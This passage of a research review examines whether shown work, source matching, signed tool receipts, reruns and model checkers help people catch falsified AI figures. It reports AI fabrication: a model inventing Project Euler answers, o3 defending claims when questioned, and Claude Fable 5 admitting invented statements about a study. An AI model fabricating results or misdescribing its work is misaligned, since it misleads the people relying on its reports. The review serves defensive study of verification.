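They also conclude that only arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But in the published numbers, the summary also did both, by smaller amounts.

All of these differences are weak evidence. Each false-acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so chance alone could move it by about 10 points in either direction, and could move the difference between two groups by about 14. The apparent benefit of showing arguments for and against, about 7 points compared with showing the answer alone, is well within that range. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers, with the trace and with the supporting explanation, are larger than chance would readily explain, and only barely.

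Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them. They said 83.0% of the time that the supporting explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Yet a different model wrote the supporting explanation afterwards, so it couldn't have been a record of how the first model worked. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). An unhelpful trace may be a mild warning sign, since most of the answers that came with one were wrong.

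### Highlights and confident wording

Some features of shown work make readers more willing to accept it without making it more accurate. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied colored highlights that link each fact in a model's steps to its source in the question. If the question mentions a deposit of $10,000, for example, the same color marks that amount in the question and in the steps that use it. The highlights were meant to make checking easier.

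In one study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the text with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

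With the highlights, students finished about a quarter faster but accepted far more wrong answers. A highlight shows only that a number came from the question, but a reader in a hurry may take it as evidence that the model used the number correctly. In the compound-interest example, the deposit, rate and number of years could all be highlighted correctly even though the balance of $14,701 is wrong.

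Highlights raised readers' accuracy by 5.7 points on right answers and lowered it by 17.4 points on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues expect an overall gain in practice because models are usually right. If 95 of every 100 answers were right, readers would judge about 83 of the 100 correctly with highlights and 78 without. But highlights would also lead them to accept more of the five wrong answers, and a reader who accepted every answer without checking would judge 95 correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure when the purpose is to catch falsifications.

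Zhou and colleagues tested interactive displays that also used color coding, an idea they took partly from this work, and their students became better at finding errors. Several differences could explain this. Their students had no time limit and had to name the faulty step, and most of what they saw was wrong. The displays also had other features, such as the summary of the problem, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the colors.

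Tone may matter as well. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers and showed each one a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's moral verdict with its reasoning. In some cases the researchers removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one.

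People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The effect of tone was largest when the reasoning was missing a step. Tone barely changed people's agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. The error-reporting rates seem to include cases with no error, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed cases on average, which is higher than the rate for any tone. Some of the drop with confident wording could therefore be a reduction in false alarms.

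Missing steps were also the hardest errors to notice. People flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the missing steps. They wrongly flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning. People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 given for sound reasoning, while those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99.

These rates don't carry over to calculations, because readers can't compute the answer to a moral question. But omissions, like the missing tenancies in the rent workbook, are probably hard to notice in calculations too. With a contradiction, the reader at least has two conflicting lines to compare.

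Training may make wrong answers more convincing. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models through their training, using AI raters in place of people. They looked at wrong answers to school word problems that had fooled the raters when shown without a justification. When the raters also saw the justification, they caught 71.7% of one model's wrong answers at an intermediate stage of training, but 60.2% after further training to produce responses that people prefer. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to make errors that were harder for the raters to catch. This may be partly because stronger models get only the harder problems wrong.

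### Visible formulas and missed mistakes

In the studies so far, readers might have missed errors because the work was long or unclear, or because it wasn't what produced the answer. An older set of experiments avoids most of these problems by showing people a simple formula that did produce the number.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The simpler version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these amounts and how the model combined them, while others saw only the predicted price.

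Two of the apartments in the first experiment were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The formula showed why the prediction was too high, but people who saw it stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, which used lower prices in case New York's were confusing people.

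The three-bathroom apartment was invented, so it had no true price. The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and people who saw the formula also estimated its price less accurately.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is odd for a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the simple version of the formula were much better at predicting the model's output, so they understood the method, but they didn't notice that it was unsuitable for this apartment.

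The participants were estimating prices rather than checking a calculation, and the model was a two-line formula rather than a chatbot. Still, their mistake is similar to checking the arithmetic in the simple-interest spreadsheet without asking whether the formula is the right one.

### When showing work helps

Readers need to know enough to judge the steps. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged correctly 80.0% of the time from the answer alone, so they hardly needed the trace. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time from the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The trace seems to have helped them, but they were still wrong about two times in five.

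Plausible work can mislead even people who are studying the subject. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes students who compared answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions where no model matched the official solution, the students labeled a wrong response as correct in 68% of their judgments. They were also choosing which model had the right answer, and this may have encouraged them to pick one even when none did.

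Readers were best at finding errors in short work. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in solutions that averaged about four steps. Participants who read ordinary step-by-step text located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on only 7.7% of the correct solutions. The list of seven yearly balances is not much longer. People who examined long reasoning traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the traces were repetitive and hard to follow, especially where the model went back and corrected itself. Some searched the web to verify individual steps. None of these experiments varied only the length, so the evidence that short work is easier to check is indirect.

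The evidence on format is mixed. Zhou and colleagues got better results from structured displays than from plain steps, but Lim and colleagues found plain steps better than several more elaborate formats. In one of those formats, which set out a plan before carrying it out, participants located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions, yet they voted for it as their favorite more than any other format.

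The two results may be compatible. The displays in the first experiment rearranged the same reasoning so that readers could see where each quantity came from. In the second, each format came from a different prompt, and some gave people more to read, such as a plan or a general template. Layout may have helped people follow a calculation, while extra text made it harder. But only 50 people took part in the second experiment, and each saw six formats, with errors in only some of them. The 95.5% could come from 21 errors out of 22, and the gap in false alarms from about three judgments.

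A specific reason for suspicion can also help. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message gave estimates further from the bad prediction, and those who could see the formula no longer did detectably worse than those who couldn't. Among people who didn't get the message, those who could see the formula again did worse.

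That warning described exactly what was odd, and a user who receives a wrong balance seldom gets a warning like that. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is much less specific, and the experiment did not test whether it would work.

Making an estimate first may give readers a reason to suspect an error. In the third apartment experiment, people guessed every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes as well as everyone else did. The experiment also differed from the others in other ways, so the early guesses may not have been the cause. For the compound-interest example, a rough estimate takes a few seconds. Interest of $500 a year for seven years brings $10,000 to $13,500, and interest on the interest should add a few hundred dollars more. A reader who has worked that out has reason to recheck $14,701, which is $1,201 above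 the simple-interest figure.

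## How often users check, and what checking costs

The people in those experiments judged answers because researchers asked them to. Someone who asks a chatbot for a loan balance can accept it without checking. The earlier formula for revealing a falsification uses c for how often people check without being asked.

### Checking in real chats

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of checking in 489,283 pairs, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from a newer release of WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of chats that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly. An AI model picked out 368,644 pairs in which the user replied to something checkable. It labeled the reply as checking if the user asked something like "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?", as challenging if the user disputed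 or corrected the answer, and as accepting if the user carried on.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). The chats cover every kind of topic, so this isn't an estimate of c for calculations. The transcripts don't record clicks or checks made elsewhere, so a user who confirmed a balance in Excel and carried on would count as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that got no reply, such as a balance someone copied into an email before closing the window.

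Some of the 28.7% would also reveal very little. "Are you sure?" sends the question back to the model that produced the number, and the model may defend its claim, as the pre-release o3 did. The labels are also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such replies the labeling model had missed.

Checking was concentrated in some conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. These figures are for conversations rather than individual users, but if checking is similarly uneven across users, the average overstates how well a typical user is protected, as in the earlier case where one user in five did all the checking.

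Users often had little to check. Language invoking research, experts or another outside authority appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% had an explicit link. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the matches in a small sample actually invoked an authority. The second may be too low, because the saved chats don't always include the links that users saw. The gap is still large. A number "based on official statistics" sounds checkable, but without a link the reader has to find the statistics first.

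Reasoning traces had no clear effect on checking. When the saved chat included a trace, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 28% higher, after adjusting for topic, model and length. The ratio of checks to acceptances was 21% higher, but this could easily be due to chance. Traces were linked more strongly to challenging than to checking in ShareChat, but more strongly to checking in WildChat. The chats with traces may have involved harder questions, on which models make more mistakes, so the traces may not have caused the extra challenges.

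Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 longer conversations with Claude. When Claude produced code, a document or something similar, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Users may have thought that polished work needed less checking, or they may have tested it outside the chat.

### Opening the code or formula

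No AI company appears to have published how often its users open the code or formulas behind a number. The available evidence comes from small experiments, in which people knew that researchers were studying them.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an Excel agent that pauses after each step and can show the formula it used and the cells the formula refers to. Only six of 16 participants (38%) used this display, although 69% had said they double-check AI calculations by hand. Some may have clicked on the cells instead, but participants in an earlier trial found that impractical when a step changed many cells. One participant trusted the new agent more than an ordinary one and so felt less need to be thorough. If other users react the same way, displaying the work could make them check less.

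People may be more willing to open an explanation when it is attached to the step they are looking at. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested a tool that explains possible security flaws in programs. Six of the 16 participants opened an optional longer explanation, a total of 12 times. Twelve participants opened the explanations of individual steps, a total of 134 times, and 11 jumped from a step to the code.

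Source links, which take one click to open, also get little use. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and didn't mention the links. ChatGPT's links got the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%.

### How analysts check

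People who analyze data for a living do check AI-written work, but they seldom recalculate the numbers.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, gave 22 professional analysts AI-written analyses to verify. The analysts often started by checking what the AI had done, and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. That order is risky when the procedure sounds plausible. In the paper's made-up example, a company wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. The answer is two, but the AI counts the units returned and answers five. An analyst who reads the explanation and skims the code might accept this, but looking at the returned orders would reveal only two products.

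Researchers who program seem to check AI-written code mostly by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 506 accounts of tasks researchers had done with AI. The researcher ran the code in 52.8% of them and read it in 19.4%. Researchers mentioned comparing the result with a known one in only 7.5%, and working out any of the math by hand in 1.2%. Those who ran the code often checked only that it finished without an error, a test that the invented Project Euler answers would have passed. Researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the method they reported.

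These accounts depend on memory, but direct observation has produced similar findings. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists analyze their own tissue images with Claude Science, an Anthropic product that writes and runs the code. The biologists consulted an image on 101 occasions and the code on 31. They recalculated numbers so rarely that the researchers dropped the category after two cases. Looking at the image is often the right check for this kind of work, but just over half of the recorded inspections were brief glances.

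One of the biologists spent 24 minutes getting the agent's script to open the results in an image viewer. While reviewing cells that the agent had flagged as unusually large, the biologist decided that "these are just big cells" and missed the actual error, which was that the agent had used an unsuitable method to draw the cells' boundaries.

### The cost of checking everything

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, students who read plain steps took about 65 seconds to check each short solution. At that rate, checking a report with 60 figures would take about 65 minutes. A model may have written the report in a few minutes, so a full check could use up much of the time the model saved.

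Checking a real report could easily take longer, because a figure in a financial workbook may depend on several sheets. The students also missed about a third of the faulty steps, so if one figure in every 60 is false, a reader with their success rate would need about 98 minutes to find each false figure.

Skipping some checks can therefore be reasonable. Checking a figure is worth the time if:

p × d × L > cost of the check

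Here p is the chance that the figure is false, d is again the chance that a check finds the problem, and L is the loss if nobody finds it. Suppose the reader's time costs $40 an hour, so a 65-second check costs about 72 cents. If one figure in 100 is false and a check finds two out of three false figures, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $108. The $630 error in the compound-interest example is well above that threshold if someone is about to pay out the balance, but an error in a figure that fills a gap on a slide would probably cost less than $108.

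### Spot checks

A reader who can't check everything can check a random sample. If a report has n figures, m of them are false and the reader checks k, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(n−m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k figures from n, and C(n−m, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all happen to be true. The fraction is therefore the chance that the sample misses every false figure. With 60 figures, one of them false, and six checks:

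1 − C(59, 6) / C(60, 6) = 1 − 45,057,474 / 50,063,860 = 10%

The table gives the chances for larger samples, assuming 65 seconds per check and that every check succeeds.

| Figures checked out of 60 | Time | One false figure | Five false figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 minutes | 10% | 42% |
| 12 | 13 minutes | 20% | 69% |
| 22 | 24 minutes | 37% | 91% |
| 30 | 32.5 minutes | 50% | 97% |
| 60 | 65 minutes | 100% | 100% |

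Spot checks are good at exposing a report with many false figures but poor at finding a single one. If checking a false figure reveals the error only two times in three, the chances in the first row fall to about 7% and 30%. Six clean checks are weak reassurance, because even with perfect checks, a report with five false figures would pass 58% of the time.

The sample has to be random, because a reader who checks the first six figures may be looking at the part that the model did properly. For example, checking only the first 200 Project Euler puzzles would have missed every answer that GPT-5.4 mini's routine fabricated.

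### Choosing what to check and how

Random sampling treats every figure as equally important, but a report's reader usually knows which ones matter, so it makes sense to start with the figures that would change a decision if they were wrong and then check a few others at random. Suppose a reader has time to check six of a report's 60 figures and uses three checks on the figures that a loan application depends on. Three random checks among the other 57 would have only a 5% chance of catching a single false figure, but a 24% chance of catching at least one of five. If any check finds a false figure, the reader has good reason to check many more.

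Changing an input can test many figures at once. A workbook might forecast revenue for each of 12 months. If the reader sets monthly revenue growth to zero, revenue should be the same in every month. If September's figure had been typed in instead of calculated, it would stand out. The reader would have tested 12 figures in a few seconds, while rereading the steps behind all 12 would take 13 minutes at the students' pace.

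Some users already check generated code and formulas by running them. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024), a study of AI-assisted data analysis, one participant ran generated code on test data first to see whether the results made sense. Another tried generated Excel formulas directly on their own data.

None of these studies compared changing an input with rereading, and reading is still useful. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) describes both testing and examining the formulas as ways to confirm that a spreadsheet is accurate. It also cites Panko's argument that inspection by several people finds the most errors. But three people who each spend 65 minutes on the report use more than three hours in total.

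Changing an input tests a calculation only if something recalculates the result. If the model gave its steps as text, asking it to redo them at 0% interest produces a new answer, which may be right even if the model made up the first one. The user can instead ask for a spreadsheet or code, use it to calculate the result at the original rate, and compare that with the model's first answer.

Changing an input also won't show that a formula answers the wrong question, such as by counting returned units instead of products, or that the model left out rows, like the three missing tenancies. To catch those errors, the reader still has to check the original request and data.

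## Checking shown work by machine

A program can check all 60 figures in a report in seconds, while a reader may have time to check only six. In the earlier formula for revealing a falsification, software can raise c, the chance that someone checks, to 1 for everything it covers. The result then depends mostly on d, the chance that the check finds the problem, which depends on what the program compares each figure with.

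### Comparing numbers with their source

A model can get a number wrong even when it only has to copy it from a database. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a model can cite a legitimate source and still misstate the figure in it.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes that the software displaying an answer should check the model's numbers against the source data. When the model looks something up, the database returns a record with an identifier, a value, a unit and a description, such as the country and year. The model has to put each number it writes inside a tag containing the record's identifier. The display software then finds the record and adds a check mark if the two values match or a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. The model can't verify its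 own numbers by typing a check mark, because the software determines their status separately.

A stated policy determines what counts as a match. Suppose a bank's database contains a balance of $14,071.00, and the model tags its number with that record:

| Policy | Model writes 14,071 | Model writes 14,701 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Verified | Flagged |
| Rounded to the nearest dollar | Verified | Flagged |
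| Alias, with "K" for thousands | "14.071K" verified | "14.701K" flagged |
| Within 1%, if the text says "about" | Verified | Flagged |
| Within 5%, if the text says "about" | Verified | Verified |

The wrong balance passes in the last row because 5% of $14,071 is about $704 and the error is $630. A policy can also be too strict. In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the exact policy flagged it.

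The software compares values but doesn't check that the model chose the right record, so it would mark a real number from the wrong record as verified. This was the most common kind of unsupported number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. A reader could still notice the mistake by opening the record's details, which the display shows beside the mark.

Proof-Carrying Numbers does not yet cover values calculated from the data, such as ratios and totals, which Solatorio leaves to future work. In the original compound-interest question, the user supplies the deposit, rate and number of years, so no database record contains the answer. Both $14,071 and $14,701 would appear without a mark.

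There is also little evidence about how well the method works in practice. Solatorio proves that a number marked as verified always matches a record under the policy, but this follows almost directly from how the software assigns the marks. Solatorio reports only that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" in how models tag their numbers. If models often omit the tags, many correct numbers will have no mark, and users may learn to ignore whether a number is marked. The World Bank has released software and an example chat application, but these don't show how reliably models tag numbers. Solatorio also hasn't tested how users interpret the marks. Nguyen and colleagues found that colored highlights made readers accept more wrong answers, so a check mark beside one number might well make people trust the rest of the sentence.

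Newer systems do check derived figures. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a report to the computation behind it, so a reader can trace a statement about 138,236 transactions to the code that counted them. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for financial trading, checks a calculated figure against its formula and requires evidence for every input. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence, because the model could otherwise invent a number, save it and cite the file. If the deposit, rate and number of years were all in accepted records, a check like this would reject $14,701.

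### Running code again and logging tool calls

The obvious way to check a number that comes from displayed code is to rerun the code. AtmosCoder-Bench grades models this way, and some business software now does something similar. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a reporting system that reruns the database query behind each figure and hides any figure that the query doesn't reproduce.

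As earlier examples showed, re-execution misses hard-coded values and routines that manufacture answers, and it can't prove that the model ran the code.

A log of tool calls can show whether the code ran, if the surrounding software keeps the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one design. The model requests a tool, and the software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, selected facts from the output, and hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data change. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt.

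The model labels each claim in its answer as tool output, an inference or something else, and cites a receipt where it has one. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If Python returned 14071.0 and the model reported $14,701 as the output, the two would not match. If the model claimed to have run Python but no receipt existed, the program would detect that the run was fabricated, even if the balance was right.

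Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The program caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 89.1% of misquoted facts and 82.3% of inferences presented as tool output. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common types of falsehood average 87%. The planted falsehoods were the kinds the system was built to catch, so real ones may be harder to detect. A receipt can't show that the tool's data were right or that the model reasoned correctly from them.

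Even a genuine log can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes every integrity check and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a channel that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The discrepancy is visible only because the gateway keeps a separate record.

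A genuine log entry can also be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each claim to the exact source passage and to the run that produced it, because a citation and a log can both be valid without supporting the sentence beside them.

### An audit that used receipts

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, uses "receipt" more broadly to mean a link from a statement to the specific evidence behind it. Someone with the files but no access to the model should be able to follow the link. The receipt shows which evidence supports the statement but not how the model reached it.

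The September 2026 audit tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents. For example, to decide whether a fund could buy more of an investment, a model might need to find the rules in force on a certain date, the clause limiting large holdings and the fund's current value. Each model had to give an answer, its confidence and a list of the files it had used. In one condition it received only the relevant documents, and in the other it had to find them in the full collection.

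The models' accuracy was between 82.9% and 89.4% with only the relevant documents, and between 67.5% and 80.5% with the full collection. Every model did worse with the full collection, by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points, but after Sánchez later excluded two defective questions, only two of the six drops were clearly larger than chance would explain. With the full collection, the models gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers, although this falls to about half under a provisional rescoring.

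These results support checking the evidence instead of relying on a model's confidence. They don't show how well receipts work, because Sánchez didn't compare models with and without receipts or measure how many false claims the receipts revealed.

The paper also describes an incident that occurred while Sánchez was preparing it with Claude Fable 5, one of the models in the audit. The model produced accurate tables from the result files but, in the same session, made three unsupported claims about the study. It misdescribed what one of the scripts did, said that the paper had no test requiring long chains of lookups, and wrote a critique based on a study design it hadn't checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. When challenged, the model said that the tables were real and admitted that it had fabricated the claims.

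A program comparing the tables with the result files would have passed every number and missed all three claims. The accurate tables may even have made the claims around them more believable. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The model also wrote that it had invented the statements "to sound complete", but an explanation given after the fact is weak evidence of its motive.

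### Checking equations while the model writes

The checks so far happen after the model has its answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check a model's equations as it writes them, so the model can fix a mistake before building on it.

Their program scans the new text for completed equations and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It skips definitions, such as x = 5, and equations whose two sides contain different unknowns, since those are usually conditions to solve. SymPy, a mathematics program, then calculates both sides. If the equation contains unknowns, SymPy tries several values for them and compares the results.

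If the sides aren't equal, the software stops the model and deletes anything written after the faulty step. It then adds a sentence to point out that the line is wrong, often with the value of each side, and the model continues from there. The software does this at most three times per problem.

Suppose the model writes:

10,000 × 1.05^7 = 14,701

The left side is about 14,071, so the check fails. In this case the correction would give the model the right balance. In a longer derivation, the model would still have to work out what went wrong. The check would miss the same error in a sentence such as "after seven years this comes to $14,701", because there is no equation to test. It would also pass the simple-interest mistake:

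10,000 × (1 + 0.05 × 7) = 13,500

The arithmetic is correct, and the program doesn't look at the question.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, running each problem five times with and without the checks:

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
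| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote 6% to 7% more text. That overhead is small for the gain, but the checks catch only some errors. Depending on the model, the program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without checks. Of those answers, 21% to 51% became right when the software intervened. The rest of the wrong answers contained no error that the program could detect. In some, for example, the model had misread the problem or started from a false premise.

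A final answer can be right even when its work fails the check. The program flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% of the model's unchecked answers were wrong. Since the program flagged at most 72% of wrong answers, about half or more of the flagged answers must have been right. In some of those cases, the model may have corrected its own mistake. The program can also reject an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions.

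### Using another model as the checker

A second model can read prose, code and formulas, so in principle it can find mistakes that equation checkers would miss, but it can also make its own. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in flawed solutions, sometimes giving them a correct solution for comparison.

On school word problems, GPT-4o found the step with the error 54.5% of the time when it wasn't given the correct solution and 63.6% when it was. On harder problems, the correct solution raised its score only from 39.3% to 43.7%. Guessing would have scored 18.3% on the word problems and 9.5% on the harder ones. One difficulty was that the correct solution often used a different method, so its steps didn't match those of the flawed solution. When Llama 3.1 405B first rewrote the correct solution to follow the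 flawed one's method, its score on the harder problems rose from 39.5% to 47.9%. Being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

Those models are old, and newer results vary widely. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 located the first error in only 4.7% to 10.0% of flawed solutions, although they recognized most correct solutions as correct. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 located the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 correct ones. Its results also matched a human check on 28 of 30 other solutions.

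Claude Opus 5.5 was given the correct solution and final answer, so its results show that a strong model can now make good use of a solution that the 2025 models used poorly. A user who asks for a loan balance usually doesn't have a correct solution, and one who does can compare its balance with the model's.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models on a harder task, judging whether olympiad proofs were correct. Each model's score was the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76.6% and 87.7%. The wording of the instructions mattered a lot. A stricter, step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3 points, mostly because the model rejected more correct proofs.

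Naik and colleagues also looked at why models accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the checker repeated the faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Sometimes it supplied an argument that the author had left out and then passed the proof. Combining 12 judgments from eight different prompts, and accepting a proof only if at least eight judgments were favorable, improved the smaller models' scores by up to 9.1 points.

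Checkers can also reject correct work because it looks unusual. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), Mazdarani and Toxtli had three small open models check solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. Some solutions included a valid but unnecessary step, such as doubling both sides first. The models rejected 76% to 85% of these solutions, compared with 2% to 8% of the ordinary correct ones. A program using exact arithmetic labeled every step correctly, so it makes sense to leave simple algebra to a program and use a model for what the program can't read.

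Asking a model to monitor its own work seems less promising. Theron had four small models state their confidence after every step, and at their first error they were still 95% to 99.9% confident on average. They were 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more likely to fix the error when Theron changed the stated confidence to 10% than when it was 95%. But inserting doubt after a correct step lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 points. A user who asks "Are you sure?" about every answer may also fix some wrong ones and spoil some right ones, although Theron didn't test that question or larger models.

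### What each check can catch

The table compares the methods on six kinds of fault. Most entries follow from how the checks work, because these studies didn't test all the methods on the same errors. The entries for a second model are the least certain, as the evidence comes mostly from mathematics.

| Fault | Matching to data | Re-execution | Tool log | Equation check | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
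| Arithmetic slip | If the data contain the right figure | Yes, if the code is correct | If a tool did the sum | If the model wrote an equation | Often |
| Invented output | Leaves it unmarked or flags it | Unless the guess was right | Yes | Only if an equation is false | Sometimes |
| Wrong input | Only a misquoted value | No | Shows the input but doesn't judge it | No | If it has the source |
| Wrong formula | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |
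| Omission | No | No | Only with a separate record | No | If it has the source |
| False description of method | No | No | Only claims about using tools | No | Sometimes |

The automatic checks are best at catching arithmetic errors and invented output, which people find tedious or impossible to check by eye. They are worst at catching wrong formulas, omissions and false descriptions, and combining several checks does little to help with these, though it does help with arithmetic and invented output. For example, a company could rerun the code, log the run and match the inputs to its database, and still publish a balance that uses simple interest when it should use compound interest.

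To find omissions, a checker needs a list from outside the model's answer. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI agents, where a checker can detect a missing record only if someone committed to the full set of records in advance. For the rent workbook with three missing tenancies, the company's own list of tenancies would serve the same purpose.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

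Each automatic check compares the answer with something else, such as a database record, a program's output or the other side of an equation. If that reference doesn't fit the user's question, a wrong answer can pass. The spreadsheet checks that always pass are an extreme case, because they compare a result only with its own inputs.

*FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies' finances, rejects any draft containing a number that its code didn't supply. But it doesn't check that the number belongs to the company the user asked about, or that the draft answers the whole question. A draft could therefore pass with a real, correctly copied revenue figure for the wrong company.

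Definitions cause the same problem. The reporting system that reruns its queries checks that a figure matches its query, but not that the query defines the figure correctly. Suppose a manager asks for last month's sales, and the query adds up every order, including those that customers later canceled. Rerunning the query will give the same total, so the system will publish it, although the manager probably wanted canceled orders left out.

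Sánchez's audit had this problem too. A program confirmed that all 420 figures in its ledger matched the stored results, but two of the 41 questions were defective. The answer key for a third question required something the question didn't ask for. Three models happened to include it and received full credit, while the other three scored zero. The stored results were reproducible, but for that question they partly measured which models gave extra information.

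To catch this kind of error, someone has to compare the calculation with the original request. A worked example from outside the model, such as one published by the bank, can help, but only if the right and wrong methods give different answers for it. For $10,000 at 5%, simple and compound interest both give $10,500 after one year, so a one-year example wouldn't show which formula was used. After two years, compound interest gives $11,025 and simple interest gives $11,000.

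## Whether having to show work deters falsification

For a person, making up a number pays when the gain exceeds the expected loss:

gain > p × L

Here p is the chance of detection and L is the loss from being detected. With made-up values, the earlier formula, a × c × d, gave a 0.112 chance of revealing a falsification. If p is that low, the loss has to be about nine times the gain to deter anyone. If software reruns every calculation and p rises to 0.9, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough.

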